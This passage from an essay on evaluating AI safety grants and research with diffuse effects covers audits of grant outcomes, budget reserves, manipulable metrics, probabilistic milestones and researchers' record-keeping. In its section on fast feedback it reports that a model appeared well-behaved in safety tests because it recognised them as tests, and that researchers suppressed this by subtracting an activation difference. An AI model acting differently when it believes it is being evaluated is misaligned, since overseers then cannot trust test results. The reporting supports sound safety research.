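| Apparent failures | 30 | 42 |
| Apparent failures audited in depth | 10 | 10 |
| Audits that find an effect | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated number of missed effects | 30 × 1/10 = 3 | 42 × 3/10 = 12.6 |
| Corrected total | 23 | 20.6 |

Before the audit, policy and technical grants seemed 2.5 times as likely as the second group to have had an effect (20 ÷ 8). After it, they seemed 1.1 times as likely (23 ÷ 20.6). The desk review appears to have found 87% of the real effects in the first group and 39% in the second. The funder can use these percentages to estimate how likely a desk review is to detect an effect in each kind of work.

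Ten audits per group leave the estimates very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from 21 to 31 effective grants for policy and technical work, and from 12 to 33 for ideas and talent, so either group could have many more effective grants than the other. The audits don't even show that the desk review misses a larger share of the apparent failures in the second group. Four of the 20 audits found an effect, and if the true rate were the same in both groups, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would occur more than half the time.

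The funder can be more confident that the gap narrows. If she assumes the same rate of missed effects everywhere (4 in 20, or 20%), the totals become 26 and 16.4, and the ratio is 1.6. The gap narrows because ideas and talent had more apparent failures that could have had a missed effect. To learn more, she needs more audits. Auditing 30 of the 42 apparent failures in ideas and talent, for example, would cut the typical error in that total from about 5 grants to about 2.

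Auditing only the failures also biases the scores, because it can raise a total but never lower it. Some of the 20 policy and technical successes may be laws that would have passed anyway. If a check found that 30% of those successes had made no difference, the policy and technical total would fall to 17, which is less than the 20.6 that ideas and talent would have if all eight of its successes held up.

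The totals also count effects without measuring their size. If the average effect in ideas and talent were worth twice as much as one in policy and technical work, ideas and talent would have produced nearly twice the value (41.2 against 23). If it were worth a third as much, they would have produced less than a third of the value. With heavy-tailed outcomes, a single unaudited grant among the apparent failures could outweigh everything else in the table. An audit corrects the record of whether grants had any effect, but estimating the value of those effects is harder and still requires judgement.

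Audits take up the time of grantmakers, who are in short supply. Twenty audits at two working days each would take 40 days. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, so 40 days of that person's time could delay about $5 million in grants. Using outside auditors would avoid much of the delay, but they would need access to confidential records.

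A grantee can't easily prepare for a random draw, but it can steer the auditor towards friendly witnesses, so the auditor should choose some of the witnesses herself. An auditor who interviews enough people will find someone who credits almost any project, so the funder should define what counts as an effect before the draw and apply the same definition to both groups. The evidence for this method comes from work in other fields, such as the ecologists' repeat visits and the smoking trial whose staff followed up with people who hadn't replied.

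### Keeping some money out of the ranking

Even a funder who corrects her scores carefully won't know how much bias remains. She can limit the damage by reserving part of the budget for work she doesn't rank by score.

Suppose a funder has 100 units of money, and traceable work yields 1 unit of good for each. Diffuse work yields 0.4 if her scores are right and 2 if they are badly biased. Moving 20 units into a reserve for diffuse work loses 20 × 0.6 = 12 units of good in the first case and gains 20 × 1 = 20 in the second. The reserve is worth having if she thinks the chance of severe bias is above 12 ÷ (12 + 20), or about 38%. The reserve also gives her recent diffuse grants to audit, a benefit this calculation leaves out. If she stopped supporting diffuse work, she could never discover that her scores were wrong.

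The funder still has to choose the recipients. She could give several people with different views a budget each, as Manifund does, or draw lots among applicants who pass a basic check. Teles and Schmitt recommend "spread betting" across organisations, strategies and even issues, and judging the return on the whole portfolio. In their view, missing an odd strategy that would have worked is as bad as paying for one that fails. Spread betting requires an institution that doesn't punish staff for a large number of failures.

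An organisation with poor traceable results can abuse a reserve by renaming its work "field-building", and a funder can abuse it by giving the money to friends. Checking basic delivery (whether the course ran, whether anyone wrote the essays) and publishing the reasons for each grant would help prevent both. There is little direct evidence on how large a reserve should be. The closest study is Azoulay and colleagues' comparison of biologists, which didn't isolate the effect of patient funding.

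For the rest of the budget, the multitask model suggests tying rewards only weakly to scores wherever the evaluator can see one kind of work much better than another. A funder might raise a renewal by 10% after a good score instead of doubling it, and avoid forcing an organisation to close over one bad score. Excellent organisations will then grow more slowly. Coefficient Giving leans the other way. Its renewals have "a special focus on ambitiously scaling-up the best performers", so the accuracy of its judgements matters more.

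### Why a decision-maker should underweight data people can manipulate

The multitask model is about what people work on. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) ask how much weight a decision-maker should give to data when people will try to improve their numbers without improving anything else.

In their model, each person has a true quality, η, and a gaming ability, γ. The decision-maker sees only

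x = η + mβγ,

where m is how easily people can manipulate the data and β is how strongly the decision depends on them. A funder might set the size of a grant by the rule y = βx + β₀, where β₀ is a constant. She wants y to match η, and her loss is the average of (y − η)². Raising β makes grants respond more to quality, but it also makes the score a worse guide to quality, because skilled gamers now try harder.

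Take a simple case in which quality and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally, and m is 1. With the best choice of β₀, the loss works out as

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the cost of responding too little to real differences, and the second is the cost of rewarding gaming.

| Funder's rule | Weight β | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use the weight that was right before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
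| Keep readjusting until the weight fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A funder who relies fully on scores because old ones proved accurate does no better here than one who ignores them. If she keeps re-estimating as people respond, she will settle on a weight of 0.68, which exactly fits the data. Frankel and Kartik prove that she should set the weight lower still. A small reduction from 0.68 barely harms the match between grants and scores, because the match is best at that weight, but it noticeably reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative.

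The funder may find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Once she has set it, grantees game less, and the data they produce would justify a weight of 0.74. She will be tempted to switch, and grantees who expect her to do so will start gaming again. She therefore has to commit to 0.59, perhaps by publishing it and keeping it for several rounds. In this example, commitment reduces the loss by only 9%, and most of the benefit comes from taking gaming into account at all. Commitment can matter much more when the best gamers tend to be the worst grantees.

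Competition makes commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank that underuses credit scores only puts itself at a disadvantage, since borrowers respond to the whole market. A small donor is in the same position. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving could change how applicants behave, and smaller funders might if they agreed on a rule. A funder with several measures should cut the weight most on those easiest to manipulate, so meetings and page views would lose more weight than the findings of a surprise audit.

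The result can reverse if skill at gaming a score is itself useful. A policy group that presents itself well to donors may also be good at persuading legislators. In the example above, once gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the funder wants, she should give the score more weight than the data seem to justify. She may also want to give it more weight if chasing the score leads people to do valuable work. The model assumes that gaming produces nothing of value, so it fits an organisation that inflates its claims better than a researcher who writes papers instead of mentoring.

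Giving less weight to scores also means giving more to something else, usually personal judgement, and applicants can work on that too.

### Judging the advocate instead of the campaign

Teles and Schmitt think evaluation should centre on personal judgement, at least for advocacy. They compare two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions. Advocates in both worked for many years with large budgets and support from business. Health care reform passed in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They write that the difference may have been mainly luck. A funder who scored the campaigns by their results would have learned little about who was good at campaigning.

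A lost campaign is weak evidence that a group lacks skill. Suppose a skilled group has a 10% chance of winning any campaign and an unskilled group has a 5% chance, and the funder thinks a particular group is equally likely to be either. One loss lowers the chance that the group is skilled from 50% to 49%. Ten losses in a row lower it only to 37%.

Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge organisations over the long term, by how well they adapt when circumstances change, whether policymakers and other groups listen to them, and what they do for others. An organisation that keeps losing its young staff to more prominent ones may be succeeding, because it trains people for the whole field. Teles and Schmitt praise conservative foundations whose staff spent their time reading what grantees wrote instead of collecting metrics from them. They say this approach has been vindicated in politics many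 times, but they don't compare these foundations with ones that took a different approach.

This method can credit a diffuse effect that would not appear in any campaign report. It takes a lot of expert time, and it is easy to corrupt. Teles and Schmitt warn that competitors may judge an organisation too harshly and friends too generously, and that all advocates have reason to exaggerate their own importance. The danger seems especially great in AI safety, where many funders and grantees know each other. Berger, for example, discloses in his letter that his wife joined MATS in December.

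Relying on reputation also disadvantages newcomers. MATS had no track record in 2019. When Coefficient Giving hired Lewis Bollard in 2015 to run its work on farm animals, it worried publicly that he was too inexperienced, and Berger now credits him and his team with improving billions of animals' lives. The funder backed both, so funders can judge people without choosing only famous ones, though Berger would be less likely to write about the unknowns who disappointed. Evaluators can reduce favouritism by reading work samples without the names, interviewing legislators' staff as well as fellow advocates, and leaving out anyone with close ties. A checklist can also discipline intuition. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing, to guide expert judgement when funders compare projects.

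Three staff members of the Walton Family Foundation, Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, disagreed with Teles and Schmitt in a reply for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They thought advocacy could be measured as objectively as a health clinic. Their main example was a report on teacher evaluation that their foundation helped to fund. The US education secretary cited it in a speech in June 2009, which they considered clear evidence of impact. For a later report by the organisation that produced the first, they planned to measure press coverage and downloads.

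The speech shows that the report reached the secretary, but he may have cited it for a position he already held, as some of the officials Weiss interviewed did. Downloads are even weaker evidence. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles gives downloads of a report as an example of a vanity metric, a number that looks good and means little. He would want to see what an organisation measures to improve its own work, but he worries that such measurement turns into an audit once a donor looks at it. A funder could address this worry by asking a grantee what it measures internally and what it changed as a result, without asking for the figures.

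### Milestones with probabilities

Lewars's procedure, which he designed for policy work, keeps objective targets but allows for luck. Before the donor pays, the donor and the grantee agree in writing on a few outcomes, and the grantee estimates the probability of each. Once a year they score every outcome, including the failures. One climate group gave itself a 25% chance of protecting a loan subsidy, 60% for preserving certain tax credits and 65% for passing a bill on permits. Failing to protect the subsidy would be no surprise. Lewars is content with one success in eight if both sides expected that from the start.

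The procedure stops a grantee from listing many hopes and later reporting only those that came true. It also gives the donor a dated record of what the grantee expected, which a later interview can't supply. Alexander's grants programme shows what can go wrong without such a record. He had promised to judge the projects in his second impact market by the same standards as new applicants. In *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, he calls this rule "meaningless/underspecified", because only finished projects have a track record. He considered simply asking experts what the results were worth.

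Lewars's examples are mostly bills, but a talent programme could use the same method. Suppose a donor funds a fellowship for 20 people who want to do AI safety research, and the organisers keep a list of 20 applicants they narrowly rejected.

| Milestone | Due | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An outside researcher considers at least 8 of the 20 projects worth building on | Year 1 | 60% |
| At least 4 more fellows than rejected applicants work in AI safety | Year 2 | 50% |
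| At least 3 employers say they would otherwise have left a post empty | Year 2 | 35% |
| At least 5 fellows name the programme when asked openly what shaped their careers | Year 3 | 50% |
| A fellow leads a team or organisation that outside specialists consider important | Year 5 | 20% |

None of these milestones rewards the organisers for enjoyment, attendance or the number of people placed alone. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants gives organisers less reason to admit people who would have found a job anyway. Asking fellows an open question about what influenced them avoids prompting them with the programme's name, but it has the other weaknesses of influence surveys.

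The probabilities add up to 2.15, so the donor should expect about two successes. But the donor can't tell from five milestones whether the organisers forecast well. Even if every probability were right and the outcomes were independent, the programme would reach at most one milestone more than a quarter of the time. And if half of each group would end up in AI safety regardless, a useless programme would still reach the second milestone by chance about 13% of the time. A donor therefore learns more from pooling milestones across many grants than from judging one grant by its list.

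Grantees can play safe by choosing easy targets, which is why Lewars scrutinises anything with a 95% chance more closely. They can also understate their chances so that every success looks impressive. A donor can discourage understatement by scoring each forecast as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), where lower scores are better. A grantee that believes its chance of success is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it says so and 0.37 if it says 30%. But this rule also favours targets that are almost certain to succeed or fail, so someone still has to judge whether the targets are worth reaching.

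Grantees' plans also change. The organisation behind the Walton-funded report set out to learn why schools so rarely replace poor teachers and found that the whole evaluation system was at fault. Walton lets grantees amend their targets through a formal process. The donor should keep the original targets alongside the new ones so that grantees can't erase failures by amending them.

Even a good list of milestones leaves out a lot. A fellow may persuade a friend to enter the field, or a rejected applicant may start studying because applying made her take the subject seriously. Neither would count towards any milestone, and the second would make the programme look worse if she took a job in AI safety. The list also omits fellows who make AI more dangerous and any effects after the fifth year. Nor can it include effects that nobody anticipated, and the value of the best diffuse work may lie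 in those. Lewars treats refusal to agree on clear targets as a serious warning sign. That is fair when an organisation won't commit to anything, but a donor who insists that the targets cover most of the work's value will push grantees back towards traceable projects.

### What AI safety funders say they do

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, says it learns from past grants but publishes little about how. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes more than a decade of learning there from "watching what impact those grants did or didn't have" and from private information about grantees. The private information probably helps the funder find effects that outsiders would miss, but outsiders can't check its judgements for bias. A commenter asked for public reflection on the funder's grant to OpenAI, which the commenter thought looked fairly terrible in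 hindsight.

Berger's letter gives a clue to what the funder credits. He writes that he struggled for years to explain its track record crisply, until staff summarised its biggest successes for its change of name. They claimed more than 100,000 lives saved in global health, over 3 billion animals helped in farm animal welfare and hundreds of thousands of new homes to come in housing. Their entry on a malaria vaccine mentions millions of children. Only the entry for AI safety has no such number. It describes the diffuse effect of helping to start the field and supporting people who went on to do important work.

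So Coefficient Giving does consider effects that it can't count, at least when it describes its own history. The letter doesn't show whether it gives them enough weight when it chooses between AI safety grants. Its technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million, compared with $46 million the year before. Auditing a tenth of them at two days each would take about 40 working days.

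Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, is more critical. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, he said that Coefficient Giving very rarely publishes reasoning that others can check. He also said that Longview Philanthropy has had to choose grants that look credible and legible, and that this often removes "99% of the impact". He offered no data for that figure, and he is building a rival system for distributing money. He was also talking about how grants look to donors beforehand, not how traceable their effects are.

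Habryka helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, in which several recommenders rank applicants and donors can see what their money would support before committing it. Between rounds, other people, called speculation grantors, can make quick grants, which the fund evaluates retroactively. Scoring the grantmaker over many grants is a sensible way to average out luck. But if the fund's evaluators find traceable successes more easily, speculation grantors will have the same reason as any applicant to favor projects likely to produce them.

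EA Funds makes the most specific promise. Its new Transformative AI Fund plans to publish quarterly reports that break down its grants by size and subject, assess their impact and explain some of its decisions. It asks donors to judge it by those reports, and expects to publish the first before the end of 2026. It also warns that people who give alone tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, an argument that favours giving through a fund. The reports should quickly show whether the fund answers applicants on time and what it supports, but they will provide much less evidence of impact while most of the grants are recent.

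## How researchers can choose and document work with diffuse effects

A researcher who spends two years on a project with no visible results may struggle to find her next job, while a funder that backs one loses some money. BlueDot, a London company that runs courses on AI safety, tells software engineers that a finished project can show employers their skill and motivation. A researcher therefore has good reason to care about visible output, but she can keep that concern separate from her estimate of how much good a project would do.

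### Comparing two projects

Suppose a researcher has six months and two ideas. One is a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for how often AI models hide their mistakes from users. The other is a series of essays about a safety problem that few people have noticed. For each project, she writes out the steps by which it could change what an AI company does, and guesses the probability of each step if the earlier ones have happened.

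| Step | Benchmark | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| She finishes something good | 80% | 50% |
| A company runs the benchmark, or other researchers take up the problem | 50% | 40% |
| This leads a company to change an important decision | 25% | 25% |
| Nobody else would soon have had the same effect | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that her work makes the difference | 2% | 4% |
| Expected value, if a changed decision is worth 100 units | 2 | 4 |

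The essays come out ahead mainly because other teams are probably already building similar benchmarks. These numbers are invented, and a real researcher's would be guesses too, but writing them down shows which guesses matter. If the chance that others take up the problem is 20% instead of 40%, the two projects tie. She could ask a few researchers whether the problem interests them before she commits six months to it.

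The table also omits effects she hasn't thought of, such as a reader changing careers. Diffuse work may have more of these, but she should allow for them in both projects. Otherwise, she will choose the essays just because vague benefits are easier to imagine for them.

She should wait until after this step to ask whether anyone could trace the effects. An evaluator who detected 80% of the benchmark's value and 20% of the essays' value would give them average scores of 1.6 and 0.8. If she had started by asking which project she could prove had worked, she would probably have dropped the essays, even though they were worth more.

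The career benefit comes last, as a separate item. Suppose the benchmark would raise a junior researcher's chance of getting a research post by 20 percentage points, the essays would raise it by 5, and the post would add 20 units to what she achieves later.

| | Benchmark | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Direct value | 2 | 4 |
| Career benefit to a junior researcher | 4 | 1 |
| Total for a junior researcher | 6 | 5 |
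| Total for an established researcher with a secure post | 2 | 4 |

The junior researcher should build the benchmark and the established one should write the essays, even though they agree about how much good each project would do directly. The junior researcher's choice is justified only if she later uses her position for something valuable. If she never updates her estimate of how much a benchmark helps her career, she could keep choosing benchmarks long after she has a secure job. She may also want the salary for its own sake, which is reasonable, but she should record that separately from her impact.

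Some published advice follows a similar order. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, from 2023, first asks whether the researcher can tell herself a believable story in which the project reduces the risk from AI, and treats quick feedback as a separate test. BlueDot's *Personal Theory of Impact visualisation* sets an exercise of at least 20 hours over two weeks, ending in a short brief on what the participant would do with six months of full-time work and why. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* warns that researchers who can't explain how today's experiment serves their larger aims may be wasting their time.

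### Why mentors recommend fast feedback

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a strong case for measurable feedback in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave after Google released its Gemini 3 model in late 2025. He starts by asking what would help advanced AI go well, chooses a long-term goal, and then looks for an objective task on today's models that can stand in for it. He allows time for curiosity, but his team aims to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything they can test.

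Nanda's reasons are that researchers fool themselves very easily, that most research directions lead nowhere, and that even a true finding may be useless. In one of his examples, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed perfectly behaved in safety tests because it had recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers measured the difference in the model's internal activity between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference. The model then seemed to stop noticing the tests, so the researchers could look for bad behaviour again. Nanda contrasts this simple method, which had a clear use, with years of more ambitious attempts to understand models completely.

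Nanda's team found that pursuing a measurable target can also waste time. In early 2024, they tried to improve sparse autoencoders' scores for reconstructing a model's activity in an interpretable form. Nanda doesn't think he learned much in those months. The team made more progress once it asked what the method could do. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler tools were better at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind.

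Nanda wants researchers to get feedback, which is different from producing results that outsiders can credit to them. An essay writer can also get fast feedback by giving a draft to five researchers, asking each to explain the problem it describes a week later, and counting how many get it right. This would test whether the essay is clear, but not whether the problem matters.

Several sources advise newcomers to favour quick experiments or short projects. MAIA, a student group at MIT, teaches participants in its AI safety course to choose experiments for the information they will provide and to run them quickly. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* recommends starting with projects of one or two months that senior researchers have approved, partly because a large company may publish something similar within weeks. A guide to interpretability from September 2025 suggests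 beginning with throwaway projects of one to five days, on the grounds that people learn skills fastest with quick feedback, whereas judgement about which problems are worth solving takes much longer to develop. It also calls public research the best credential a newcomer can have.

These are good reasons for a beginner to choose small, measurable projects, but they concern learning and employment and don't show that such projects do more good. The advice also comes from experience and hasn't been tested in a controlled comparison. Ethan Perez of Anthropic describes a still more practical approach in *How I select alignment research projects*. He works on a problem if people consider it important and he thinks he can make progress on it. He adds that he doesn't have especially strong intuitions about alignment. One critic thought others shouldn't copy how he chooses projects.

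Progress in AI may weaken the case for measurable work. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* cites Joe Carlsmith's view that research with clear numerical targets is the easiest to automate. If AI systems can soon build a good benchmark in a few days, it is more likely to get built anyway, and a person adds less by spending six months on it.

Established researchers can more safely do work that is hard to trace, and their essays are more likely to find readers. They can help junior colleagues do such work by stating exactly what each person contributed. The interpretability guide warns that references are often so inflated that employers trust only those from people they know. A specific account from a respected researcher can therefore give a junior colleague some of the evidence of ability that a paper would have provided.

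### Records that cost little

A researcher can make the diffuse effects of her work easier to assess by writing down what she expects before she starts, much as Lewars asks grantees to do. For the essays, she might give a 30% chance that at least two other research groups will be working on the problem within two years. She should also predict what would happen without her, such as a 40% chance that someone else would draw attention to the problem in that time. If she emails these predictions to a colleague, an evaluator can later confirm when she made them.

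*Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (Bressan and Hoxtell, 2023) describes how think tank staff who work on ending violent conflicts track their influence. They write down their objectives at the start of each year, log their meetings and publications, and rate whether each activity gave someone new knowledge, changed their attitude or changed their behaviour. This scale makes it harder to present a well-attended briefing as a change in policy. But staff rate their own work, the records take effort to update, and some meetings are confidential.

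Notes on who used an idea, and for what, are useful if the researcher makes them at the time. An evaluator can learn very little from "A company researcher liked my essay", but "On 12 March a company researcher said she had dropped one of her tests after reading my second essay" provides a person to contact and a change to verify. The notes should include people who read the essay and found it useless, because an evaluator who sees only successes can learn little about how often the work succeeded.

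Researchers can also record what influenced them. BlueDot's exercise includes a log of the people a participant has talked to, what she has read and what she has learned from each. If more researchers kept such logs, or named the conversation behind a project in their acknowledgements, evaluators would have evidence of diffuse effects from people with no stake in the credit. These records would also reduce the memory problems that weaken later surveys.

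Statements from users are most convincing when they describe a specific change and come from someone who gains nothing by praising the work. A competitor who admits to borrowing an idea is more credible than a former student who needs a reference. Unprompted remarks are more convincing still. Bressan and Hoxtell's interviews with think tanks found that some of the clearest examples of impact were officials telling staff that the think tank's research had helped them make a decision. Even those officials could have been polite or mistaken, so the researcher should record what changed as well as who said so.

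Ten minutes a week adds up to about nine hours a year, and it is probably wise not to plan much more than that. All of the think tank representatives whom Bressan and Hoxtell interviewed struggled to find the resources to measure their impact, and none claimed to have a measurement system that was useful in all cases.

### What records can't fix, and the cost of claiming credit

A researcher can record only the influence she hears about. Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017), in *Refining advocacy assessment*, point out that much advocacy happens in private conversations, often with no record. Both sides may have reasons to overstate or understate how much a conversation mattered, so an evaluator may not know which way their accounts are wrong. The same few people also tend to work on an issue for years, moving between government, charities and funders, which leaves few independent witnesses.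 SKAPE, a research group at the University of Edinburgh, adds in *Why real policy impact is so difficult to evidence* that some organisations are reluctant to credit research that influenced them.

Good notes can't establish what would have happened without the work. One think tank in Bressan and Hoxtell's study hosted a debate with an unpopular candidate in a local election, and the candidate went on to win. The think tank could document the debate perfectly and still not know whether it had gained the candidate any votes. And if funders start to reward good records, researchers who keep them will look more influential than equally influential colleagues who don't.

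Collecting evidence of influence can also harm the relationships that produced it. Most of the evidence for this comes from UK universities, where the REF rewards documented impact. Mark Reed, who trains researchers to work with people outside universities, reviews a book by Richard Watermeyer in Fast Track Impact's *New book calls for civil disobedience to fight “dehumanising” impact agenda* (2019). One researcher in the book discovered that their university had asked partner organisations to rewrite their testimonials to its specification. Another felt ashamed that partners might think the whole collaboration had been for the university's benefit. According to Fast Track Impact's *Does REF create a conflict of interest for researchers* (2018), the number of requests overwhelmed some organisations before the 2014 assessment, and one large company refused to provide testimonials at all.

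Public claims carry a greater risk. Reed gives the example of a researcher who works closely with civil servants and then announces that a policy is based on their study. The claim is probably false, and if it is true, it may embarrass the official whose job was to weigh all the evidence. A charity that asked the researcher for help may need to show its own funder that it achieved the result, and it may be slower to ask again if the researcher takes the credit. A Hewlett Foundation article reports that some think tanks avoid claiming impact partly because they fear losing access to policymakers.

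Reed's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he also reports benefits from the REF, such as more recognition for applied researchers. But the incentive he describes is easy to understand. In *Rethinking Policy Impact*, Boswell, Smith and Davies (2022) argue that impact assessments encourage researchers to seek individual credit when they might do better to collaborate or build on a wider body of knowledge. They recommend stronger support for impact claims that several universities make jointly. On Think Tanks' *Stop complaining about the trust deficit* goes further and tells think tanks to give the credit away.

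An AI safety researcher who advises officials could keep a private record of her work, ask before naming anyone, and describe her work as one of several influences. She could show the record to a funder in confidence, or wait to publish it until the official has moved on. Donors who rely on public information will then underrate her. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety groups have lost access because of public claims, but a researcher whose influence depends on a few officials could lose much of it.

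### Wei Dai's list

Some researchers mainly work to change what other people pay attention to. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Wei Dai writes that much of his intellectual output has been an effort to make certain AI risks easier to understand, for himself and others. His list includes the possibility that AI will manipulate people's values, that the great power AI gives people will corrupt them, and that short pauses in AI development will achieve surprisingly little because there are so many separate risks. He wants to reach AI researchers, funders, company leaders, policymakers and their advisers, including future AI advisers. He finds it hard not to feel some hopelessness about explaining every problem to everyone who needs to understand it.

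A reader asked whether anyone outside the circle of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had made progress on these problems. Wei Dai could think of little such progress. But he said his main aim was to stop people from building or deploying extremely capable AI while decision-makers were unaware of the problems. He therefore proposed judging the work by how much better this wider audience understands the problems, and said its main weakness was his limited reach beyond LessWrong.

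An evaluator could test this by asking a sample of company leaders and legislative staff which unsolved problems should delay a powerful AI system, having them explain a few problems from the list, and repeating the survey two years later. The think tank's scale would help because an official may understand a problem without thinking it important, or think it important and do nothing. If understanding increased, the evaluator would still need to ask where people had learned about the problem, preferably before mentioning Wei Dai. If it didn't increase after years of effort, the work would have failed by Wei Dai's own measure, even if its arguments were good.

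Research that changes what people pay attention to might still not reduce risk. One commenter argued that companies would ignore even a complete solution to some of these problems because they pursue profit. Another replied that company leaders would gladly accept a way to keep control of AI, since losing control would harm them too. As with safety policies, settling this disagreement would take cases in which a company gave something up to deal with a problem. Interviews about what leaders believe would not be enough.

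Another commenter suggested recognising failure earlier by recording how much time people have spent trying to explain how an unsolved problem would lead to catastrophe. The longer they try and fail, he argued, the less likely the problem is to cause one. Suppose a convincing explanation has a 50% chance of existing, and each month of serious work has a 20% chance of finding it if it does. One unsuccessful month lowers the 50% to 44%, and six lower it to 21%. This assumes that each month brings a fresh attempt, and a difficult problem could take longer. But a researcher who followed this rule would know when to move on, and showing that a problem doesn't matter would also let others stop worrying about it.

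The same commenter hadn't noticed many problems on the list that started out obscure and later acquired a compelling explanation. Wei Dai's dated posts could help document such a case, since they show what he argued and when. He would also need evidence from the people whose minds changed, ideally collected while they still remember what they used to think.
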